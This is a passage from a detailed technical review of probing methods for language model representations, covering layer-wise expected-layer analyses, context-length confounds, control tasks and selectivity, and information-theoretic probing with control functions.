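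Another problem is that some gains are negative. Each probe in the series has all the previous probe's information plus one more layer, so its score should never fall if it measures only the information available. Yet Niu and colleagues found that drops were common and substantial. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute them to distracting features that a new layer can add, which lead the probe to overfit. If so, each gain depends on both what the layer contributes and how well the classifier handles a larger input, and so does the expected layer, which is calculated from the gains.

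Niu and colleagues also built a probe, GridLoc, which learns a separate set of weights over layers and tokens for each sentence. They trained it on ten tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random starting points for each task. The layer it relied on most varied between sentences and between starting points. The standard deviation of this layer across sentences was 1.2 layers for predicting whether the subject is singular or plural, and 2.4 for predicting tense. The token it relied on most was much more stable. For subject number, the probe concentrated on the subject noun, or on the piece of it that carries the ending.

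GridLoc separated surface properties, such as sentence length, from the rest, but it hardly separated syntactic from semantic tasks. The rank correlation between a task's preferred layer and its level (surface, syntactic or semantic) was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. The second figure depends on the benchmark's classification of tense, subject number and object number as semantic, though Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that these are arguably grammatical. None of the ten tasks tests coreference, so GridLoc provides little evidence about whether coreference appears in later layers than grammar.

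These objections weaken the idea of separate stages more than they weaken the average order. Niu and colleagues suggest that the same data would fit a network in which surface, syntactic and semantic information runs in parallel through all layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

### How the distance between words changes the order

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the original findings but disputed the explanation. They suspected that some tasks appear in later layers because their examples involve words farther apart. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the start of its first span to the end of its last. For a dependency, this is roughly the distance between a word and its head. For a named entity, such as "Bank of England", it is the length of the name.

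Such differences can reverse an average. In this invented example, dependencies have a lower expected layer than named entities at both lengths:

| Task | Short contexts | Long contexts | Share of long contexts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 80% | 5.4 |
| Named entities | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

The overall figures put dependencies later, only because most of their examples are long. (The calculation assumes that context adds the same total gain in every group.)

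Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on BERT-base for seven tasks and divided the test examples into ranges of context length. Within every range, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. The order would reverse if all the dependencies had a context length of at least nine and all the named entities had a length of three to five. The expected layer for coreference, semantic roles and dependencies rose as the test included longer examples.

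When Slobodkin and colleagues gave two tasks the same distribution of lengths, the difference between the tasks' expected layers became more than 50 times as large for one pair and shrank by 86 percent for another. By varying the lengths separately for each task, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the lengths do not fully determine the ranking. The example ranking that Slobodkin and colleagues give still places dependencies before semantic roles and semantic roles before coreference. But the difference between semantic roles and coreference can become negligible, so the claim that BERT resolves "who did what" before "who is who" depends heavily on the choice of sentences. Slobodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths.

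Examples also differ in difficulty for reasons other than distance. A probe can often recognise "chef" as the subject of "chopped" from the words alone, but Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald found that the roles of atypical nouns emerge only in later layers. A dataset with more of these nouns would raise the expected layer for grammatical role in the same model.

### Present, easiest to read, or computed there

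The claim that BERT "handles" coreference in some layer can mean three things. The information may be present there, meaning that some classifier can extract it. It may be easiest to read there, meaning that a given probe scores higher on that layer than on others. Or the layer may compute it, adding information that the words' embeddings in earlier layers did not contain.

Comparing separate probes on each layer mainly shows where information can be read, rather than where the model computes it. In the 24-language study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, the probes for subjects and objects were most accurate in layers 7 to 10 of multilingual BERT's 12 layers for every language. These may not be the layers that compute which noun is the subject. Each layer of a Transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, so information from layer 4 can still be readable at layer 9. Grammatical role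 may also be present in the layers before and after the peak, in a form that is harder for the probe to read.

The gains behind the expected layer come closer to answering the third question, because they measure only what a layer adds to the layers below. But a gain can come from rearranging information that was already there. As explained earlier, a linear probe cannot identify the agent if the embedding records the noun's position and whether the clause is passive as two separate numbers. If layer 5 combined them into a single number, the linear probe's score would jump at layer 5, even though a probe with a hidden layer could have identified the agent from layer 4. The layer that appears to matter therefore depends partly on the probe. Hewitt and Liang found something similar when they compared ELMo's two layers by selectivity as well as accuracy.

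Attention heads provide a different kind of evidence because they move information between words. The BERT-base head that Clark and colleagues found to link mentions with their antecedents is in layer 5 of 12, so some of the coreference computation plausibly happens there. To confirm this, researchers would have to disable the head and check whether embeddings in later layers lose the link.

### Other languages and newer models

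*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied probes for four tasks to a Dutch BERT and to multilingual BERT, and found roughly the same average order in both as in the original English BERT. For every task, the most informative layers were earlier in the multilingual model, so layer numbers are hard to compare even between two models of the same design. A closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging also showed that the pipeline was less neatly ordered than it appeared from the overall scores.

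For newer models, the broadest comparison is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), which covers 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, and six languages. It tests two properties of single words: lexical identity, such as whether "walked" is a form of "walk" or of another verb, and inflection, such as tense or number. It does not test dependencies, semantic roles or coreference, so it does not show whether those three appear in newer models in the same order as in BERT.

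Inflection can be read from every layer. In the 2025 version of the paper, Li and Subramani report that linear probes predicted it with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at every layer in most languages, and with 85 to 92 percent accuracy in Turkish. Accuracy for lexical identity started at 80 to 100 percent in the first layers and then declined. It fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-large, a later relative of BERT, from about 90 to 30 percent.

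Probes with a hidden layer lost less accuracy on lexical identity than linear probes did, so at least part of the decline comes from a change in how the models encode the information rather than from its loss. A researcher using only a linear probe could have wrongly concluded that the models keep a word's identity only in the early layers.

Probes read inflection about equally well at every layer, but their success with grammatical role varies by layer. The form "walked" suggests its tense, so a probe can succeed before the model has mixed in any context, whereas the form "onion" doesn't indicate the word's role.

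Li and Subramani also tested steering, which means adding a vector to an embedding to change what the model does with it. In the middle layers of some models, a few directions account for most of the variation between embeddings. Steering worked less well in those layers, even though probes could still read properties from them with high accuracy.

In decoder-only models, the choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer, because a word's embedding can't reflect later words at any layer. A probe on "chef" could fail at every layer to detect a relation that a probe on the later word "chopped" would find. Researchers who report results by layer for these models therefore also need to report which token's embedding they used.

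## Does the embedding hold the structure, or did the probe learn the task?

A probe's score depends on the layer and token that researchers choose, but also on what the probe learns from its labelled examples. If an embedding preserves all the words of a sentence and their order, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task that a parser could learn from the text. A high score would then reflect the probe and its training data more than the language model. In a blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt compares this to training a network to label a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

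The main suspicion is that the probe has memorised labels for individual words. A probe can usually identify a word from its embedding, so it can learn each word's most common label and use other information only to refine the guess. Hewitt's post illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The model's embeddings don't distinguish R from S, but a probe that can identify the words can memorise which are R and which are S. The probe will score highly, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model distinguishes the two.

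### Untrained networks that almost match trained ones

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found signs of memorisation when they compared trained recurrent networks with one that had random weights. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted part-of-speech tags (45 possible) and supertags (1,327 possible) on Penn Treebank text. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it. The supertag of "chopped", for example, records that it takes a subject on its left and an object on its right, so supertags are closer to grammatical role than part-of-speech tags are.

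They trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, then on 10 percent and 1 percent of them. The table gives the accuracy of always choosing a word's most frequent label, followed by the best results from layers that mix in context:

| Task and share of the training data | Most frequent label | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
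| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech. With 1 percent of it, the untrained network was 20 points behind and did worse than the simple rule.

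Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. An untrained network, like the random-weight encoder described earlier, still blends neighbouring words, so a probe with enough examples can learn to recognise a combination and recall its tag. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word, out of about 1,000, from the network's state at a given word. The classifiers did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained networks did better on grammar even though nearby words were harder to identify from their states, which is good evidence that training had added grammatical information.

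Probes could also memorise single words. When Zhang and Bowman gave each word type a random vector with no context, their probes still tagged about 90 percent of words correctly, the same as giving each word its most frequent label. Random vectors contain no grammar, so all of that accuracy came from the probes' training.

### Random labels that only a probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang measure how much a probe can learn by itself using control tasks, which replace the linguistic labels with random ones but give every token of a word type the same label. Because the labels are random, no language model can have learned them in advance. A probe can still learn them because they are consistent, but only by memorising the label for each word type.

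The control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly assigns each word type one of the 45 tags, with probabilities that match how often the tags occur in the corpus. If "onion" is assigned the tag for past-tense verbs, every "onion" in the training and test text counts as a past-tense verb. To answer correctly, the probe must identify the word from its embedding and have memorised its label.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding a word's head. The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so they could not simply assign each type a fixed position. Instead, each type randomly receives one of three rules: attach to itself, attach to the first word of the sentence, or attach to the last. For some words of "The chef chopped the onion before she served it", the draw might come out like this:

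| Word | Real head | Rule drawn for the type | Head in the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef | chopped | first word | The |
| onion | chopped | last word | it |
| she | served | itself | she |
| before | served | last word | it |

In "The onion rolled off the board", "onion" would attach to "board", again the last word.

The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task.

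A probe that does well on real labels but poorly on random ones has high selectivity, so its success on the linguistic task is harder to attribute to memorising words.

Control accuracy has a ceiling because a probe can't learn the random label of a word type absent from its training data. Suppose that 95 percent of test tokens belong to types in the training data and that guesses on the rest are right 10 percent of the time. The highest possible control accuracy is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 95.5 percent. A probe that memorised all the random labels and tagged 97 percent of real tokens correctly would have a selectivity of 1.5 percentage points. A small positive selectivity therefore doesn't rule out complete memorisation.

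### Small gains in accuracy, large losses in selectivity

Hewitt and Liang ran both pairs of tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo. The probes with hidden layers had 1,000 units in each:

| Task and probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
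| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's main text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for a version with dropout. The 6.6 here is the difference between the two accuracies.)

For tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised linguistic accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by almost 22. The small linguistic gain could easily come from the probe's greater ability to memorise. For heads, the hidden layer raised linguistic accuracy by 3.3 points, but the same probe learned the control task's random rules slightly better than the real heads.

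ELMo's embeddings may still encode syntax despite the negative selectivity. A high control score shows that a probe could have reached a good result by memorising, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related objection that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser. Selectivities for different tasks are also hard to compare. The tagging control has 45 possible labels and the head control has only three rules, so the linear probe's 26.0 and the bilinear probe's 6.6 are not on the same scale.

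Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear tagging probes with those of ten probes that had a hidden layer. The larger probes were better at telling nouns from adjectives inside phrases, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank tags "rental" as an adjective but the linear probes labelled it a noun. However, the larger probes often labelled the singular name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural, an error the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probes separately detected signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them. If this explanation is right, the distinction came from the larger probes themselves, and the errors are weak evidence about ELMo.

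### Which limits on the probe helped

Restricting the probe often raised selectivity at little cost. The table shows the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked with the help of their control tasks, compared with the defaults:

| Task and probe | Restriction | Linguistic accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.2 → 97.0 | 26.0 → 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.3 → 97.2 | 4.5 → 16.6 |
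| Heads, bilinear | weight decay of 0.01 | 89.0 → 91.0 | 6.6 → 7.9 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | weight decay of 0.1 | 92.3 → 90.5 | −0.7 → 6.2 |
| Heads, two hidden layers | 50 hidden units | 93.9 → 92.8 | 1.9 → 3.0 |

A matrix of rank 10 can use only ten combinations of the numbers in an embedding, and weight decay penalises large weights. (The settings follow the caption of the paper's results table. The main text instead gives 45 hidden units for tagging and weight decay for both head probes with hidden layers.)

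A probe with ten hidden units tagged parts of speech almost as well as one with 1,000. A part-of-speech distinction can apply to thousands of words, while the control task requires memorising a separate fact for each word, so a small hidden layer hurts performance on the control task much more. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, but it considerably lowered accuracy in predicting syntactic heads.

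Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. With 40 percent dropout, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the tagging probe with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the one with two. The bilinear head probe's selectivity, however, rose from 6.6 to 16.7.

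Dropout probably had little effect on tagging because it is meant to stop a classifier from fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in the test set. The labels in a control task do recur, because "onion" has the same random label in both sets. Memorising that label improves the test score, so a method that closes the gap between training and test scores does little to prevent it. Ending training early also had little effect on tagging, although it made the head probes with hidden layers more selective.

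### When selectivity changes a comparison

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again, along with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors. Each cell gives linguistic accuracy, with selectivity in brackets:

| Embeddings | Tagging, linear | Tagging, one hidden layer | Heads, bilinear | Heads, one hidden layer |
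|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) | 79.9 (−4.3) | 86.5 (−9.0) |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) | 89.7 (6.7) | 92.5 (−1.0) |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 89.5 (1.4) |

With the linear tagging probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate, but layer 2 is 5.4 points more selective. Control accuracy is 71.2 for layer 1 and 65.2 for layer 2, so words are harder to identify from layer 2. Layer 1's small accuracy advantage may therefore come from word identity, which helps with tagging, rather than from a clearer representation of part of speech. According to Hewitt's post, the result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it.

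The reversal is less certain for predicting syntactic heads. Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe, but their table gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. That probe is also 5 points more accurate on layer 1. The evidence therefore still mostly favours layer 1 for head prediction, the task closer to grammatical role.

The comparison with the untrained network is the stronger argument for looking at selectivity. A tagging probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1 on the untrained network and 97.0 on ELMo's second layer, which would suggest that ELMo's training contributed nothing. But the linear probe is 10.8 points more selective on layer 2 than on the untrained network. Words are harder to identify from layer 2, so the probe has to get more of its accuracy from something else, probably part-of-speech information that ELMo learned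 in training. For head prediction, accuracy alone shows the benefit of training, because both ELMo layers score higher than the untrained network.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found this, but its control accuracy dropped sharply on a random model, whereas Hewitt and Liang's untrained network made memorisation easier.

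### A control for mention pairs

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for part-of-speech tags and dependency heads. Their method extends easily to a probe that separates subjects from objects, since each noun type can receive a fixed random label, such as "object" for every "chef". Coreference is harder because the label belongs to two mentions, each of which may contain several words. Aduah and Meyer (2025) faced the problem of multi-word spans with names of people and places in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*. They found it "not obvious" how to extend control tasks to these spans, and compared their probes with randomly initialised models instead.

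There seems to be no published control task for coreference, but one can be derived from the same two requirements, randomness and consistency. The task reduces each mention to its main word, so that "the chef who had trained in Lyon" becomes "chef". It then randomly assigns each pair of word types *u* and *v* a label *C*(*u*, *v*), yes or no, with "yes" as frequent as it is in the real data. Every chef–she pair in the corpus gets the same label, whether or not "she" refers to the chef. The closest precedent is *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which attached random labels to pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens for probes that predict how often words occur together.

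Accuracy on this control would have a low ceiling, because pairs of words recur much less often than single words. Suppose that half of all pairs corefer and that only 40 percent of test pairs combine two types that were also paired in training. A probe that memorised the training pairs perfectly would get those right and half of the rest, so its accuracy would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 70 percent. A coreference probe with 90 percent accuracy would then have a selectivity of at least 20 percentage points, mainly because so few test pairs could be memorised. Researchers would have to report the ceiling, or score only the test pairs that had occurred in training.

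An alternative is to assign each word type at random to one of *k* groups and call two mentions coreferent if their types are in the same group. About one pair in *k* is then labelled coreferent. The probe has to memorise one group per word instead of one label per pair, so it can label new combinations of familiar words. If 95 percent of the words had appeared in training, and the two words in a pair were independent, the probe could work out the label for about 90 percent of pairs. With two groups, it would also guess about half of the remaining pairs correctly, so the ceiling on its accuracy would rise to about 95 percent.

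In the chef sentence, suppose that "chef" and "it" fall in one group and "onion" and "she" in the other:

| Pair | Real label | Random label per pair | Random group per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef–she | yes | no | no |
| onion–it | yes | yes | no |
| chef–it | no | yes | yes |
| onion–she | no | no | yes |
| chef–onion | no | no | no |
| she–it | no | no | no |

The pairwise labels contradict one another because they link "it" to both "chef" and "onion" but do not link "chef" to "onion". Sorting the words into groups cannot produce such contradictions, so groups are more like real coreference.

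Either version would measure how well a probe can memorise word pairs. In business news, for example, a probe could learn that "company" and "it" usually corefer and label them coreferent without using the sentence. A high control score would suggest that the probe can do this.

Neither version would detect a probe that relies on a general rule. Suppose a probe answers "yes" whenever two mentions agree in number and gender. It would do fairly well on real pairs, including pairs of unseen words, and perform at about chance on the random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though it could not tell apart two women in the same sentence. The same is true of a probe that always picks the nearest mention. High selectivity would therefore be weaker evidence for coreference probes than for part-of-speech probes, because agreement and closeness settle so many coreference cases.

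### Control tasks in current research

Control tasks are now a standard recommendation, and Barez and colleagues list them first among six methodological standards for probing. Some recent studies follow the original method closely. Aduah and Meyer, for example, gave every word in a part-of-speech dataset for six African languages a random tag and trained probes with 50 hidden units on seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end.

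Wang and colleagues used selectivity to follow what two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, learn over 19 stages of training. Their tasks included dependency relations, for which the control assigned one random relation to each word type. Probe performance usually rose throughout training.

Other studies use "control task" more loosely, which affects what their selectivity figures mean. If each occurrence of "onion" gets a new random label, nothing a probe memorises in training will help on the test text. Even a very large probe will then score at chance, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses labels of this kind and acknowledges that they do not measure the probe's capacity.

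*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each test question a fixed random answer letter and treats above-chance accuracy on these letters as a sign of probe capacity. But it evaluates by cross-validation, so if each question occurs in only one fold, the probe is never trained on the letters of the held-out questions. Its accuracy on this control then also stays near chance, whatever the probe's size.

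The largest application is in *Holmes*, a benchmark of 208 probing datasets by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues. They report an average selectivity of 0.31 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. To save computation, they measured it only on models of up to 200 million parameters. They also found that datasets with higher probe scores tend to have higher selectivity, and took this as strong evidence that the scores are reliable. The evidence is weaker than that, because selectivity is the probe score minus the control score, so the two would rise together even if the control score were the same for every dataset.

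Some of the newest controls preserve a cue that could explain a probe's success. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes Pythia-160M for categories of word meaning, shuffles labels only among tokens of similar frequency, length and spelling type. If common words tend to belong to one category, they still do after the shuffle. A probe has to score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones to show that it has found more than frequency.

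Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did the same with position. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason in writing, then copied single vectors from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. A probe predicted from each vector whether the copy would lead to a correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. The table shows the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, averaged over 25 tasks:

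| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position explains only a little of the probes' success. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar control on models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes score no better than position alone would allow. On the bracket task, they score 24 percent, compared with 100 percent for probes trained on the real labels.

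The within-position shuffle would work well for grammatical role. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef", position always reveals the role. Shuffling the roles among words in the same position would change nothing, so the control score would equal the real one and selectivity would correctly be zero. If half the sentences were passive and the probe had to find the agent, the first noun would be the agent only half the time. After the shuffle, a probe that used position alone could then only guess. For coreference, researchers could shuffle the labels among pairs of mentions that are the same distance apart, so that a probe using distance alone would have no selectivity.

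## Is selectivity the right test of a probe?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. Their argument starts from a definition of what probing measures and leads them to doubt that probing can reveal anything about a language model.

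### Probing as a measurement of information

Pimentel and colleagues define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If each label *t* has probability *p*(*t*), the entropy of the labels in bits is

H(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*).

Two equally likely labels, such as subject and object in a balanced dataset, have an entropy of 1 bit. If nine nouns in ten are subjects, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because the label is easier to guess.

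The mutual information between the labels *T* and the embeddings *R* is the entropy of the labels minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the embedding:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

Nobody can calculate H(*T* | *R*) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each embedding. A probe estimates those probabilities, and its average cross-entropy loss is

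loss = H(*T* | *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

Here *p* stands for the true probabilities and *q* for the probe's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from *p* and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least the remaining uncertainty, and H(*T*) minus the loss is at most the mutual information.

The probe in the worked example about the chef gave the correct label a probability of 0.80. Its loss in bits is −log₂ 0.80, or 0.32, which implies that the embeddings carry at least 0.68 bits of information about the role. Doubling the weights cut the loss to 0.09 bits and raised the estimate to 0.91. (A real estimate would use test data, not two training sentences.) The embeddings were the same both times, so the lower figure was an underestimate. By this reasoning, the best-performing probe always gives the tightest estimate, and a simple probe has no advantage.

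Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the embedding encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy" because, under their definition, learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing. A probe can predict labels in new text only from information in the embedding. If it has memorised that "onion" is usually an object, it can use this only because the embedding identifies the word as "onion".

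### An embedding cannot hold more than its sentence

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, says that calculation cannot add information. For any function *f* of a sentence *S*,

I(*T*; *f*(*S*)) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).

BERT computes its embeddings from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's syntax than the sentence does. If every embedding is unique, they cannot contain less either. Some function BERT⁻¹ then recovers the sentence from its embeddings, and applying the inequality twice gives

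I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = I(*T*; *S*).

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original text. Computing embeddings from the text can't add information, and none is lost if the text can be recovered from them. Researchers using a perfect probe would therefore learn about English rather than BERT.

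They considered the uniqueness assumption mild because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so the chance that two sentences share exactly the same vector is effectively zero. They ignored the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

Later work on GPT-style models largely supports the assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a model that starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps gives any two different texts different vectors at their last token. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical vectors in any model they tested. Rounding seems to matter only when it is severe. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric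 Robustness*, found no identical vectors in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but found a modest number after rounding to 4 bits.

However, the assumption as Pimentel and colleagues worded it is false for single words in these models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the vector for "chef" in "The chef chopped the onion" contains less information about the chef's role than the sentence does. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a perfect probe on "chef" would measure how well the words "The chef" predict the role, which is still a fact about English.

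If embeddings are unique, mutual information is a poor measure of what a model has learned. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues also covers models with random weights, so by this measure an untrained model has as much information about grammatical role and coreference as a trained one. Yet Zhang and Bowman's probes, when trained on little labelled data, did far better on trained networks than on an untrained one.

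Nikolaou and colleagues' attempts to recover text from a model's vectors show that information can be present but hard to extract. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. In principle, a text can also be recovered from its last vector alone, but they had no efficient way to do it.

### Control functions and gain

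Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and proposed control functions as an alternative to control tasks. A control task randomises the labels, whereas a control function keeps the real labels and removes information from the embedding. Theirs remove the context by mapping each embedding to its word type and then to a single vector shared by every occurrence of that type. In one version this vector comes from fastText, a collection of context-free word vectors. In the other it starts out random and training adjusts it along with the probe.

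The gain is the information that the control function *c* removes:

gain = I(*T*; *R*) − I(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*).

Because H(*T*) cancels out, researchers can estimate the gain by training one probe on each kind of vector and subtracting the losses. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this is the same procedure as subtracting a baseline's score. In practice, gain is close to Tenney and colleagues' comparison with their lexical baseline, expressed in bits.

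For dependency labels, Pimentel and colleagues gave the probe the vectors of a word and its head. These are the results for English, with 48 labels and multilingual BERT:

| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left | Information found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.48 bits | 0 bits | |
| One trainable vector per word type | 1.35 bits | 3.13 bits | 72% |
| fastText | 1.00 bits | 3.48 bits | 78% |
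| Multilingual BERT | 0.45 bits | 4.03 bits | 91% |

BERT's gain over fastText is 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55 bits, or about 12 percent of the 4.48-bit label entropy. This was the largest gain among the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues tested, and in five of them the gain was below 5 percent. They take these results to mean that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

That conclusion depends on the choice of denominator. The two words alone account for 3.48 bits, so no embedding could add more than the remaining 1.00 bit. BERT adds 55 percent of that and cuts the error rate from 22 to 9 percent. For a study of contextual embeddings, the share of the remaining uncertainty that BERT removes is more informative, because it excludes what the words alone provide.

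### Why some gains are negative

On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It was ahead by 0.27 bits in Korean and 0.16 in English, but behind by 0.13 in Turkish, 0.11 in Tamil and 0.06 in both Basque and Finnish. It was also slightly behind in Indonesian and Telugu.

A true gain cannot be negative, because a control function only removes information. But the estimate also includes the errors of the two probes, each measured by its KL term:

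estimated gain = true gain + error of the fastText probe − error of the BERT probe.

In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's error must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's.

Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the gain was positive in Marathi, with about 3,000 training words, and negative in Finnish, with about 163,000. The fastText vectors may also have had an advantage because they were specific to each language and used the letters inside each word, which helps in languages whose word endings reveal the part of speech.

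The negative gains are a problem for the advice to use the best possible probe. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the best, but even these probes fell measurably short of the ideal. In practice, a study measures how much information a given kind of probe can learn to extract from the embedding with a given amount of training data. That amount depends on how the embedding arranges its information, whereas mutual information does not.

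### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove ambiguity. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task every "love" has the same label. They also object that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most frequent label if the word is new. Finally, they ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, most obviously of its words, and choosing probes for selectivity favours those that memorise poorly.

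Hewitt and Liang took the larger probes' errors on names such as "Systems" as a sign that those probes were less faithful to ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probes made fewer mistakes overall, so the smaller ones are more likely to mislead researchers about what the embeddings contain.

The objection about lookup tables is weak. A control task is supposed to measure how well a probe can act as a lookup table, so a lookup table should score well on it.

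The objection about memorisation does not distinguish what the model has memorised from what the probe has memorised. A language model that has learned that "onion" is a noun has learned something about English, but if the probe learned this from the treebank, its success is no evidence about the model, and it makes sense to discount it. Selectivity is a crude way to do this because control accuracy also rises when an embedding makes words easy to identify.

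The objection about ambiguity is more serious for grammatical role than for parts of speech. Each word's most frequent tag is correct about 90 percent of the time, so a control task that gives each word one fixed label imitates tagging reasonably well. But many nouns are subjects in some sentences and objects in others. A probe that memorised one role per noun would score lower on the real task than on the control task, so control accuracy would exaggerate how much of the real score memorisation could explain.

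Researchers can also keep memorisation from helping a probe by testing it on word types that are absent from its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the characters in words, does this, which makes a control task unnecessary. A probe for grammatical role could likewise be trained on some nouns and tested on others. It could still learn that foods tend to be objects and apply this to an unfamiliar food, so the study would also need a baseline with fixed word vectors. The approach is less practical for coreference because English has so few pronouns that "she" and "it" have to appear in both the training and test data.

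### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

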